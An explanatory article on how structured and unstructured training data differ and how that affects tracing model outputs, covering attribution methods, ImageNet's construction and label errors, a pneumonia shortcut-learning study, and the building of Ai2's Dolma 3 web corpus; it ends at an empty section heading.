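# Structured and unstructured training data, and why uncurated data makes a model's outputs harder to trace and explain

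## What structured and unstructured data are, and what it means to explain an output

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. They range from a bank's spreadsheet of past loans, with one row per borrower, to billions of pages collected from the web. People commonly call the spreadsheet structured and the web pages unstructured. But "structured" has at least four meanings, and asking why a model gave an answer can mean two different things. This ambiguity makes it hard to test the common belief that a model trained on tidy, purpose-built data is easier to account for than one trained on whatever the web contains.

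### How a model learns from data

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a loan application into a probability of default, or a stretch of text into a guess about the next word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, the input passes through many layers of simple connected units, and most of the parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, gives the example of an image model whose first layers might learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers might combine edges into faces or objects.

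Training proceeds in small steps. The model makes a prediction on an example, or more often on a batch of examples. A formula called the loss turns the prediction into a number, which is larger the worse the prediction was. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Finally it moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for its gradient and η for a small step size, the basic rule is:

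θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇ℓ(θ(old))

Practical systems refine this rule but follow the same principle. The finished parameters accumulate over a very large number of such steps and contain no record of which example caused which adjustment. This is true whether a neural network is trained on a spreadsheet or on the web.

In supervised learning, someone has supplied the right answer for each example as a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and the loss measures how far the prediction fell from that label. Self-supervised learning takes the answer from the data itself. A language model reads part of a text and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes this training as starting with random weights, then repeatedly taking a sequence of text, predicting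 each symbol from those before it, computing the loss, and adjusting the weights to make the true sequence more likely.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the loss on the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about 2.3 if the model gave "chocolate" a 10 percent chance and about 0.7 if it gave 50 percent. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

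ℓ(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gave to the token that came next. Researchers call the loss cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Greene uses a base-2 logarithm and points out that the loss then equals the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. Training a language model to reduce this loss therefore also trains it to compress text.

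Developers also evaluate models by computing the same number on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this number for 13 OpenAI models, using a fixed sample of the company's own code. They found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. An outsider can learn from such figures how well a model predicts, but not which training text made it predict well.

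Next-token prediction needs no human labels, so developers can apply it to enormous quantities of text in pretraining, the first and largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers turn it into one through post-training. This includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on smaller datasets chosen for a task or domain, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a reward for those that people prefer or that a program can check as correct. Raschka's rough but helpful summary is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

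A modern assistant has learned from a web corpus, from labelled datasets, and from rewards, which are neither structured nor unstructured data. The phrase "trained on unstructured data" therefore describes only the largest part of its training.

### Four meanings of "structured"

The oldest meaning of structured data comes from databases. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its *Big Data Interoperability Framework* as data with a predefined data model or organisation. NIST describes records as rows of a table, and gives text, images and video as examples of unstructured data. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Big data — Overview and vocabulary* (2019) is a little stricter, requiring structured data to follow predefined rules that have been stated and made known. It defines unstructured data as having no structure beyond the level of the record or file, with free text as the example.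 Both organisations recognise an intermediate category for records that mix fixed fields with free text. In the database sense, then, structured data has a schema, which is a fixed set of named fields that every record fills in.

People who build models often use "structured" to mean labeled, meaning that each example carries the answer the model should learn to give. The word can also mean that somebody chose which examples to include for a stated purpose. Finally, it can mean that the data have a documented provenance, a record of where they came from and what was done to them. According to MIT News, researchers who audited more than 1,800 text dataset collections defined provenance to include a dataset's sourcing, creation and licensing history, along with its characteristics.

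These properties often occur together, which is why people use one word for all of them. But data can have some of them without the others, as five common kinds of data show.

| | Schema | Labels for a task | Selected for a purpose | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of past loans | Yes | Yes, if a column gives repayment | Partly: the bank kept it to run its business | Usually good, in the bank's own files |
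| Labelled photo collection | No | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| Wikipedia | Partly | No | Yes, but for readers | Good, edit by edit |
| Raw web crawl | No | No | Hardly | Thin: an address and a date |
| Written instructions with answers | Barely: two fields of free text | Yes | Yes | Varies |

The photo collection causes most of the confusion. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Explaining a PyTorch Image Classifier* describes such models as "trained on unstructured data", which is correct by NIST's definition because a photo is a grid of pixels with no field called "ear" or "wheel". But somebody chose the categories, gathered photos to fit them and labeled each photo with its category. Apart from the missing schema and possibly provenance, the collection is about as structured as training data get. If an analyst finds an image classifier harder to explain than a loan model, the reason may be the missing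 schema or the different kind of model. The finding is not evidence about labels or selection, since both datasets can have labels and the photos are, if anything, more carefully selected. A comparison between the photo collection and a web crawl is relevant to labels and selection, because neither has a schema.

Wikipedia's editors did not write it to train a model, and its articles are not labeled with answers for a task. However, its page histories record each change, when it was made, and the account or IP address it came from. Wikipedia's hosts keep these histories, but a corpus will not include them if its developer copies only the article text.

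Even the loan table, which looks like the clear case, needs some care. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so its past lending decisions determined which rows exist, and it made those decisions without considering what a model might later learn from them. The instructions with answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning technically have a schema, but it reveals little about the contents, because a column named "answer" can hold a poem or a tax calculation. The answers may come from hired writers or, in distillation, from a stronger model whose outputs the new one learns to imitate. If the dataset's makers don't record which, a later reader may be unable to tell.

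"Structured" also has a newer usage. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text, sorted by a taxonomy with categories such as "Social/Forum", and calls the result "structured web data". The tags add a schema that describes each document, but the text itself remains free-form. The collection is not a labelled dataset in the supervised sense, because the tags are not answers that a model should learn to give.

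"Uncurated" also needs caution, because curation comes in degrees. Curation means choosing, filtering, weighting or annotating data before training. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers filter out harmful content, remove duplicates and try to balance topics and sources. A web corpus processed this way is much more curated than a raw crawl, but far less curated than a set of photos that people chose and labelled one at a time.

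### Two questions about an output

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan, and the applicant asks why. One answer is that a low income and a recent change of address lowered the score. This explains the output through the features of the input and the steps inside the model. Another answer, which may also be correct, traces the output to the training data. The bank's records contain several hundred borrowers with recent address changes who defaulted during one bad year, and without those rows the model would have approved the loan.

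The second reply concerns influence, which is how much the model's behaviour would change if a training example were removed, added or given a different weight. Explanation in the narrower sense, as opposed to influence, concerns the finished model and the input it is given. It may score parts of the input, such as columns, pixels or words, or identify the components inside the model that produced the output.

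In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) put all of this into one notation for a model f and an input x. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score φᵢ(x) for its effect on the output f(x). Component attribution gives a score γₖ(x) to each internal part of the model, such as a single unit or a layer. Data attribution gives a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example. They argue that the three methods rely on the same techniques, although research communities that rarely read one another's work developed them. For example, one can score a pixel by greying it out and seeing how the prediction changes, or score a training example by removing it, retraining the model, and comparing the predictions.

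Removing a training example is similar to greying out a pixel, but it takes far more computing because it requires training a new model rather than running the finished one again. For a table of 10,000 loans and a model that trains in a minute, testing every row separately would take about a week. For a model whose pretraining lasts two months, testing a single document would take two more months on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues name this computing requirement as the main limitation of the approach, and many later methods are designed to approximate its result without retraining. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the question of which training data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

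*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) separates the two questions sharply. Its scores for concepts inside the model come from the model's own computation, but its scores for training data do not. It retrieves training passages that resemble the output and describes the result as a proxy for influence rather than a causal account. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) instead argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation, because it can show why certain examples mattered. The loan case gives this some support, since the fact about the bad year explains why the model came to treat address changes as a warning, which studying the applicant's form could not reveal. But the two questions still need separate answers, because an analyst could know every influential row without knowing which column tipped this decision, or the reverse.

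### The claim

The claim at issue covers both questions: as training data become less curated, influence becomes harder to measure and outputs become harder to explain.

Versions of this claim are common, but they give different causes. IBM's catalogue of AI risks includes a concern about provenance. IBM warns that without accurate documentation of how developers collected and curated the data, it may be "harder to satisfactorily explain the behavior of the model". It adds that access to the data is not enough if nobody recorded how they were cleaned, modified or generated. A companion entry, *Unexplainable output risk for AI*, attributes poor explanations to complex deep-learning architectures and to training data that outsiders cannot inspect, neither of which is a lack of structure in any of the four senses. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,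 contrasts software that people design piece by piece with the "less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a very large corpus. In this contrast, the size of the corpus and the method of training matter at least as much as the state of the data.

A chatbot's training data are less curated than a loan model's, but there are also vastly more of them. The chatbot is also a far larger model, it went through several kinds of training, and its developer has probably not published what went into it. The fact that chatbots' outputs are harder to explain is therefore only weak evidence that uncurated data are the cause.

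The claim can be tested once each meaning of structure has its own prediction. If schemas matter, explanations should be less useful when inputs have no named parts, because a score attached to a pixel means less to a person than a score attached to "income". Missing labels should make it less clear which training examples could have taught a given behaviour, because there is no stated task. Poor selection would leave investigators unsure what the corpus contains, and so what to look for. Where provenance is missing, they might correctly identify an influential passage but still be unable to find out who wrote it or how it got into the corpus.

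## How a labelled dataset is built, and what it settles before training

The makers of a labelled dataset decide what the possible answers are, and what counts as one example, before any model is trained on it. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under English nouns, is a large-scale example. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto easily won the yearly contest built on ImageNet. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* describes this result as widely considered a turning point for modern AI.

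### The making of ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database in which psychologists and linguists at Princeton University had grouped English words by meaning. Each group of synonyms stands for one concept, and the concepts form a hierarchy in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. WordNet holds about 80,000 noun concepts, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of them. WordNet separates the senses of a word, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine became different categories, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. A person who sees only the name "crane" cannot tell which category it refers to.

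The team searched for candidate photographs by sending each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one search result in ten was accurate. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that search engines of the time relied mostly on captions and tags.

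People then had to remove the other nine. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks, saw the definition of a concept, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and clicked on those that contained the object. Some categories needed more agreement than others, so Deng and colleagues had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each category, and calculated how likely an image was to be right given its votes. Two yes votes and no dissenting votes meant a 97 percent chance for "cat", but only 83 percent for "Burmese cat". The team then collected votes on each remaining image until it reached a fixed level of confidence. More than 50,000 workers took part, and they had over 160 million candidate images to sort.

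ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research uses a much smaller subset, the 1,000 categories of the yearly contest. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "a model trained on ImageNet" typically means a model trained on the 2012 version of this subset. That version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. No category contains another, so a model never has to choose between "dog" and "husky". The organisers included 120 dog breeds to test fine distinctions. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7 percent.

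A table of past loans is also a labelled dataset, but it is built differently. Its columns for income, address and employment come from the bank's application form, and an explanation can later refer to them by name. The bank had the loans first and added the labels once each borrower had repaid or failed to, whereas the ImageNet team chose its labels first and then looked for images to fit them. A loan label also records an event, rather than an opinion that several strangers share about a picture, as an ImageNet label does. Even so, someone at the bank had to decide whether "defaulted" means 30 days late or 90, and that decision determined what the model would learn to predict.

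### What an investigator gains

Suppose a model trained on the contest subset labels a photograph of a tiger "cheetah". It had 1,000 possible answers, so the question "why cheetah and not tiger?" has a definite meaning. An investigator can look through every training image in both categories, at most 1,300 for each, for mislabelled cheetahs or tigers photographed in unusual places. Each example is one photograph with one label, so removing an example and training again also has a clear meaning. Given the dataset's stated purpose, the answer is a mistake rather than a joke or a figure of speech. Anyone who doubts a label can check the photograph, just as an auditor can look up a loan in the bank's records.

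ImageNet is weaker on provenance. Its makers could name Flickr and other search engines as the sources of the photographs, but they had not dealt with the people who took them or appear in them. *Large image datasets* (2020), a critique of such collections, puts the number of consensual images in ImageNet at zero. Provenance also matters for checking labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues correct the label of a photograph marked "Saharan horned viper", a snake that closely resembles a sidewinder. They established that it was a sidewinder through a reverse image search, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A record of where the picture came from would have made the search unnecessary.

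### Writing the decisions down

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the makers of every dataset publish such information in a standard form. They took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions. Several would help someone trace a model's mistake, including whether the makers know of errors in the data, who did the labelling and for what pay, whether the makers kept the raw data, and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

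Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write these answers by hand, because the writing is meant to make them think while they can still change their plans. They also made clear that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or track the history of individual items. Even a perfect datasheet for ImageNet would have described the search engines and the voting without identifying the snake.

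Getting people to fill in the form honestly is also difficult. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. They also acknowledged that datasheets take time and can expose a company to legal risk. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for only three popular tables, among them German Credit, and uses a shorter format for the rest because full datasheets took too many resources.

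Datasheets have become a standard recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset before adding it to their registers. How often people follow such advice is less clear. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) points to more than 2,000 academic citations as evidence that datasheets are popular, but it reports adoption on a major platform, Hugging Face, only for model cards, the equivalent document for models.

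### Wrong labels

Careful construction does not guarantee correct labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They examined test sets, the portions that researchers keep back to grade their models, or the whole dataset where it had no separate test set. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they let a model pick the suspects. They obtained its predictions for examples it had not trained on, and from the pattern of disagreement with the given labels they estimated the share of wrong labels, ρ:

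ρ = 1 − Σᵢ p(given label = i, true label = i)

The sum is the estimated share of examples whose given and true labels agree. The team flagged ρ · n examples in a dataset of n, starting with those where the model scored another label furthest above the given one. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged example and chose the given label, the model's highest-scoring label, both or neither. The team counted the given label as an error unless at least three workers chose it alone.

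| Dataset | Contents | Flagged labels checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
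| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 (sample) | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (validation) | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 (sample) | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate across the ten datasets is 3.3 percent. Northcutt and colleagues found that simpler datasets and those curated more carefully by humans generally had fewer errors than datasets that relied on automated collection. This modestly supports the view that curation makes data easier to account for, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show how much of the difference in errors is due to curation.

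The figures are also too low, because the workers saw only examples that the model had flagged. Experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images and found problems with 16 percent of them, so the team estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20 percent. But in more than half of the problem images in that sample, both labels fitted, as with a photograph of two objects. The same calculation gives about 9 percent if it includes only images whose given label was plainly wrong.

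The most thorough audit so far reached a similar result. Volkov and colleagues trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Another third of all images deserved more than one label. For those images, they write, the search query that had found the picture typically determined which object the ImageNet label named.

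ImageNet's makers could measure 99.7 percent partly because their workers only had to confirm a proposed label and saw no alternatives. A person who is shown a sidewinder and the definition of a horned viper will probably confirm the label, and so will the person who checks the answer. Volkov and colleagues asked a harder question and had to keep revising what counted as a correct answer, deciding, for instance, whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Their labels have limits too, since none of the seven was a wildlife expert and the models' suggestions may have swayed them.

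Wrong labels in a test set distort a model's score, and a model trained on wrong labels can learn to repeat them. When Volkov and colleagues regraded models with the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose by 5.1 percentage points, while that of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, rose by only 0.05 points. EVA-02 was still well ahead overall, but on single-category images whose old label was wrong, it gave the right answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 had learned the labellers' habits as well as how to recognise the objects.

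Northcutt and colleagues had reported a stronger version of this. Among 34 models, the one that best matched the original labels on mislabelled images fell to 29th place once they corrected those labels, and the last-placed model, the small ResNet-18, came first. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives the old wrong answer cannot also give the new right one, so some reversal is built into the comparison. The corrected labels were also a ResNet-50 model's guesses, which workers had confirmed, and this probably favours the closely related ResNet-18.

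Errors also pass from one dataset to the next. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, estimates that about 36 percent of its labels are incorrect. A model that correctly names the object in a mislabelled picture is marked wrong, so anyone who collects the images that models get wrong will also collect mislabelled ones. Researchers can also use influence scores to search training data for suspect labels.

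### Categories that a photograph cannot settle

The photographs in all these audits could, at least in principle, show which label was right, but the full ImageNet also contained 2,832 categories of people, many of which can't be verified from a photograph. These categories came from WordNet, whose nouns for people include "philanthropist", "hypocrite" and "loser", and the ImageNet team had tried to find pictures for all of them. Crawford and Paglen found a photograph of a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labelled "snob" and one of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure". For their project ImageNet Roulette, they trained a model on the people categories alone and let the public upload portraits to show how it would label them.

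That model's answers are easy to trace. If it labels someone a loser, the investigator can open the folder of photographs with that label. The trace is complete, but it gives no reason to believe the answer, because nothing in those photographs showed that the people in them were losers.

Crawford and Paglen think the problem goes deeper than a bad word list, because images do not describe themselves and sorting people into kinds is always a social and political act. ImageNet's own team treated the problem as repairable. Yang and colleagues had twelve graduate students review the categories, and the students judged 1,593 of them offensive or potentially offensive. The team announced that it would delete these categories along with 600,040 images. It considered only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories visual enough to use. In a statement to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed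 the removal as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

The ImageNet team found that the images under "Bahamian" mostly show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and workers had agreed only on those. The voting that made the labels reliable therefore also made these pictures unrepresentative. Even if every label in such a category is correct, a model trained on it will learn that Bahamians wear costumes. Few models were trained on ImageNet's categories of people, however, because the 1,000 categories used in its contest include only three of them: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

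### Correct labels and the wrong lesson

A model can also match its labels in a way nobody intended, by relying on a rule that works on the data at hand but fails when conditions change. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented a case in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and from the third system, in Indiana.

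The model's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about their lungs, would have scored 0.861. The model could have used this rule, since a network of the same kind could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9 percent of the time.

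Two further results suggest that the model did use the hospital system to predict pneumonia. When the team scored it on each system separately, so that identifying the hospital could not help, its score fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. They also built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each system, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent and changing only how the cases were divided between the two. Models trained with far more of the cases in one system did better on new images from the same mixture than a model trained on an even split, but they did no better on images from Indiana.

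Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the score there is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. The three systems' labels also came from different methods. Curators in Indiana read the radiologists' reports, the NIH used a program with handwritten rules, and for Mount Sinai the researchers trained a language-processing model on 405 reports they had labelled themselves. These differences may explain some of the drop, but they cannot explain the results from the artificial training sets, where the sources of the labels stayed the same and only the balance of cases changed.

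The labels specified which X-rays showed pneumonia but not how the model should recognise it, so training on flawless labels would have rewarded the same shortcut. The researchers were able to expose the shortcut because they knew which hospital system each image came from and could separate and rebalance the hospitals. If the same images and labels had been pooled without that record, the researchers would have had little reason to doubt the model's score of 0.931.

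Removing a suspected cue is less reliable than having a record of how each image was made. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes models that had to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. Researchers had cropped the X-rays to the lungs and removed several known giveaways, but the models still relied on traits of the data source. One possible cause is that a hospital used a particular X-ray machine only in its COVID ward, so faint features of that machine's images indicated the diagnosis. An investigator could test that idea only if someone had recorded which machine took each image.

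## How a web corpus is built, and what is known about its contents

There may be no record of how a web page was produced, and converting the page into training text discards much of the information it did contain. A hospital, by contrast, can usually look up which machine took an X-ray, even when a dataset leaves that out.

Outsiders can follow this process only for corpora whose makers publish their methods. An early example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from 2020, which holds about 156 billion tokens from a single snapshot of the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an especially full account of Dolma 3, the corpus of about 6 trillion tokens behind the Olmo 3 family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The paper includes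 document counts for most of the steps, and Ai2 has released the data and the code.

Suppose the page is a 2011 thread on a gardening forum. One member asks how often to water tomatoes, a second gives sensible advice, and a third jokes that tomatoes prefer beer.

### Crawling and text extraction

All three corpora draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages and publishes the copies in regular snapshots. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links, stores the thread's HTML along with the page's address and the time of the visit. The visit may happen ten years after the gardeners wrote, and the address identifies the forum but not the people who posted.

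The crawler might also never have reached the forum. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites research which found that the way crawlers discover and choose pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A hobby forum with few inbound links is at a disadvantage before anyone has judged its text.

The HTML code contains tags that separate usernames, dates, quoted posts, links and adverts. Ai2 used a program called Resiliparse to strip out the code and keep the readable text, which also removed images and most of the layout. A username may remain in the text, but nothing marks it as the author of the sentence that follows. The joke about beer appears directly below the sensible advice, and a reader can tell them apart only by their wording.

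Ai2 collected the academic papers in Dolma 3 separately. Its own crawler gathered 238 million PDF files, and a tool named olmOCR converted them to plain text. During clean-up, Ai2 deleted references to web addresses, so a sentence that cited an online source no longer shows where its claim came from.

### Filtering and the removal of copies

Ai2 began with 252.6 billion web documents. It removed pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves or contained common spam phrases. A small classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, identified the language of each remaining page, and Ai2 kept only the English ones. Ai2 then applied a last set of rules about individual sentences, which left 38.8 billion documents after the filters had removed 84.6 percent of the original set.

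Filtering for personal information took more judgement. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper was meant for the public. For its PDFs, Ai2 therefore used two of Google's Gemma models to check the opening of each document, one for sensitive details and the other for the type of document. Rules based on their outputs removed 4.9 percent of the files. The choice of which files to keep depended on context, but the text used for training does not include those judgements.

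The next task was to remove copies, which Ai2 did in three rounds. In the first, it calculated a short fingerprint from each document's text and deleted documents whose fingerprints matched. This removed 67 percent of the pool and left 12.8 billion documents. The second round looked for near copies, such as the same article under two different page headers. A standard measure of this is the Jaccard similarity:

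J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of short text fragments in two documents, so J is the share of all their fragments that both contain. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too much computation, so a method called MinHash first finds likely matches with far less. Ai2 kept the document in each group of near copies that Common Crawl had visited most recently, which left 9.8 billion documents.

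That choice can obscure where a document came from. If another website republished the tomato thread and the crawler visited it later, the corpus holds the republished version under the second site's address. An investigator who correctly identified the document as the source of an output would go to the wrong website.

In the third round, Ai2 searched the documents for passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, that occurred more than once. It kept at least one occurrence of each passage and deleted others, along with some short stretches of text between them. This removed 14 percent of the text and left 9.7 billion documents. Most of the deleted text was probably menus and page footers, but the rule could also delete a long quotation from a forum post and leave only the reply to it.

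Even a corpus documented this well is hard to reproduce exactly. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes language models trained on the mixture that Ai2 released. Some passages in the released web text are marked for deletion, but the release doesn't include instructions for applying the marks, so the SwaFlow team left the passages in. The marked passages appear in 14.3 percent of the documents but make up only 1.63 percent of the text. A researcher who wanted to remove one document and repeat Ai2's training would first have to settle details like this.

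### Scoring and mixing

Ai2 then ran two more classifiers over every remaining web page. One assigned the page to one of 24 topics, such as "Politics" or "Science and Technology". The other gave it a quality score. Ai2 had trained this one to tell ordinary filtered web text from collections of instructions, simple explanations and conversations with chatbots, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. The tomato thread might score well because it consists of a question and replies, even though it contains a joke.

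Dividing each topic into 20 quality tiers gave 480 groups of pages. For its previous models, Ai2 had simply kept the top 10 percent of web text as ranked by a quality classifier, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes the data behind Olmo 2. FineWeb's makers also produced FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version that keeps only educational content. It has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

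For Dolma 3, Ai2 chose the proportions of the topics and sources by experiment. It trained many very small models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in different proportions, and measured their loss on a range of tasks. From the results it fitted a formula for each task that predicts the loss from the proportions. It then looked for the best mixture according to those formulas. In symbols, Ai2 chose the shares w so as to

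minimise (1/K) · Σₖ fₖ(w), subject to wᵢ · B ≤ r · nᵢ

where fₖ(w) is the predicted loss on task k of K, B is the total number of training tokens, nᵢ is the number available from source or topic i, and r is the greatest number of times Ai2 was willing to repeat the same text, about four to seven. Within each web topic, it then favoured the higher quality tiers and repeated some of their pages.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mix | Share of the mix | Average uses of each token |
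|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

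Web pages supply three-quarters of the text in Ai2's training mix and have the least detailed records. Wikipedia is one of the best-documented sources because it keeps edit histories, but it supplies 0.04 percent of the text, and Ai2 took the articles without those histories.

The mix contains at most 3.15 billion different pages from the main web collection, or about one in 80 of the documents at the start. Such a corpus is heavily selected, although people often call it uncurated. ImageNet's makers, by comparison, kept roughly one candidate photograph in ten. The two datasets differ in who made the selection and what they recorded. An ImageNet photograph was included because people agreed that it shows a husky. The tomato thread was included because it scored in a certain tier of a certain topic, and because small models trained on more of that topic had a lower loss, but nobody decided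 what the thread should teach.

The topic and quality scores describe the document, so they are not task labels either. Ai2 kept material with set answers, such as question-and-answer pairs, out of this stage because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens. It could also raise benchmark scores enough to spoil comparisons between other sources. Some developers do add topic or source labels to the web text itself.

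### Tokens and sequences

Finally, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. Tokenizers split words differently, so the number of tokens in a corpus depends on which one is used. The SwaFlow team counted 6.35 trillion tokens in the Dolma 3 mixture, while Ai2 counted 5.93 trillion. The passages the SwaFlow team left in can account for only a small part of the difference. For code, the team's count was 27 percent higher than Ai2's.

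Developers then usually join the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of equal length, often several thousand tokens. The tomato thread might share a sequence with half a court ruling and a recipe, while a long book fills many sequences. Each adjustment of the parameters uses a batch of sequences from unrelated documents. Ai2's release reflects this process. It reconstructs what the program sampled during training and counts a document as included if at least one of its tokens was used.

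An investigator may still be able to find the thread's address and the date of the crawler's visit in a separate file, if the developer has kept it. The model learned only from the tokens, which in most corpora do not include the address, the date or any statement of who wrote what. Removing an example is also less clear-cut than for ImageNet, because an investigator must first decide whether the example is the sequence, the document or every copy of the document.

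### Later layers of data

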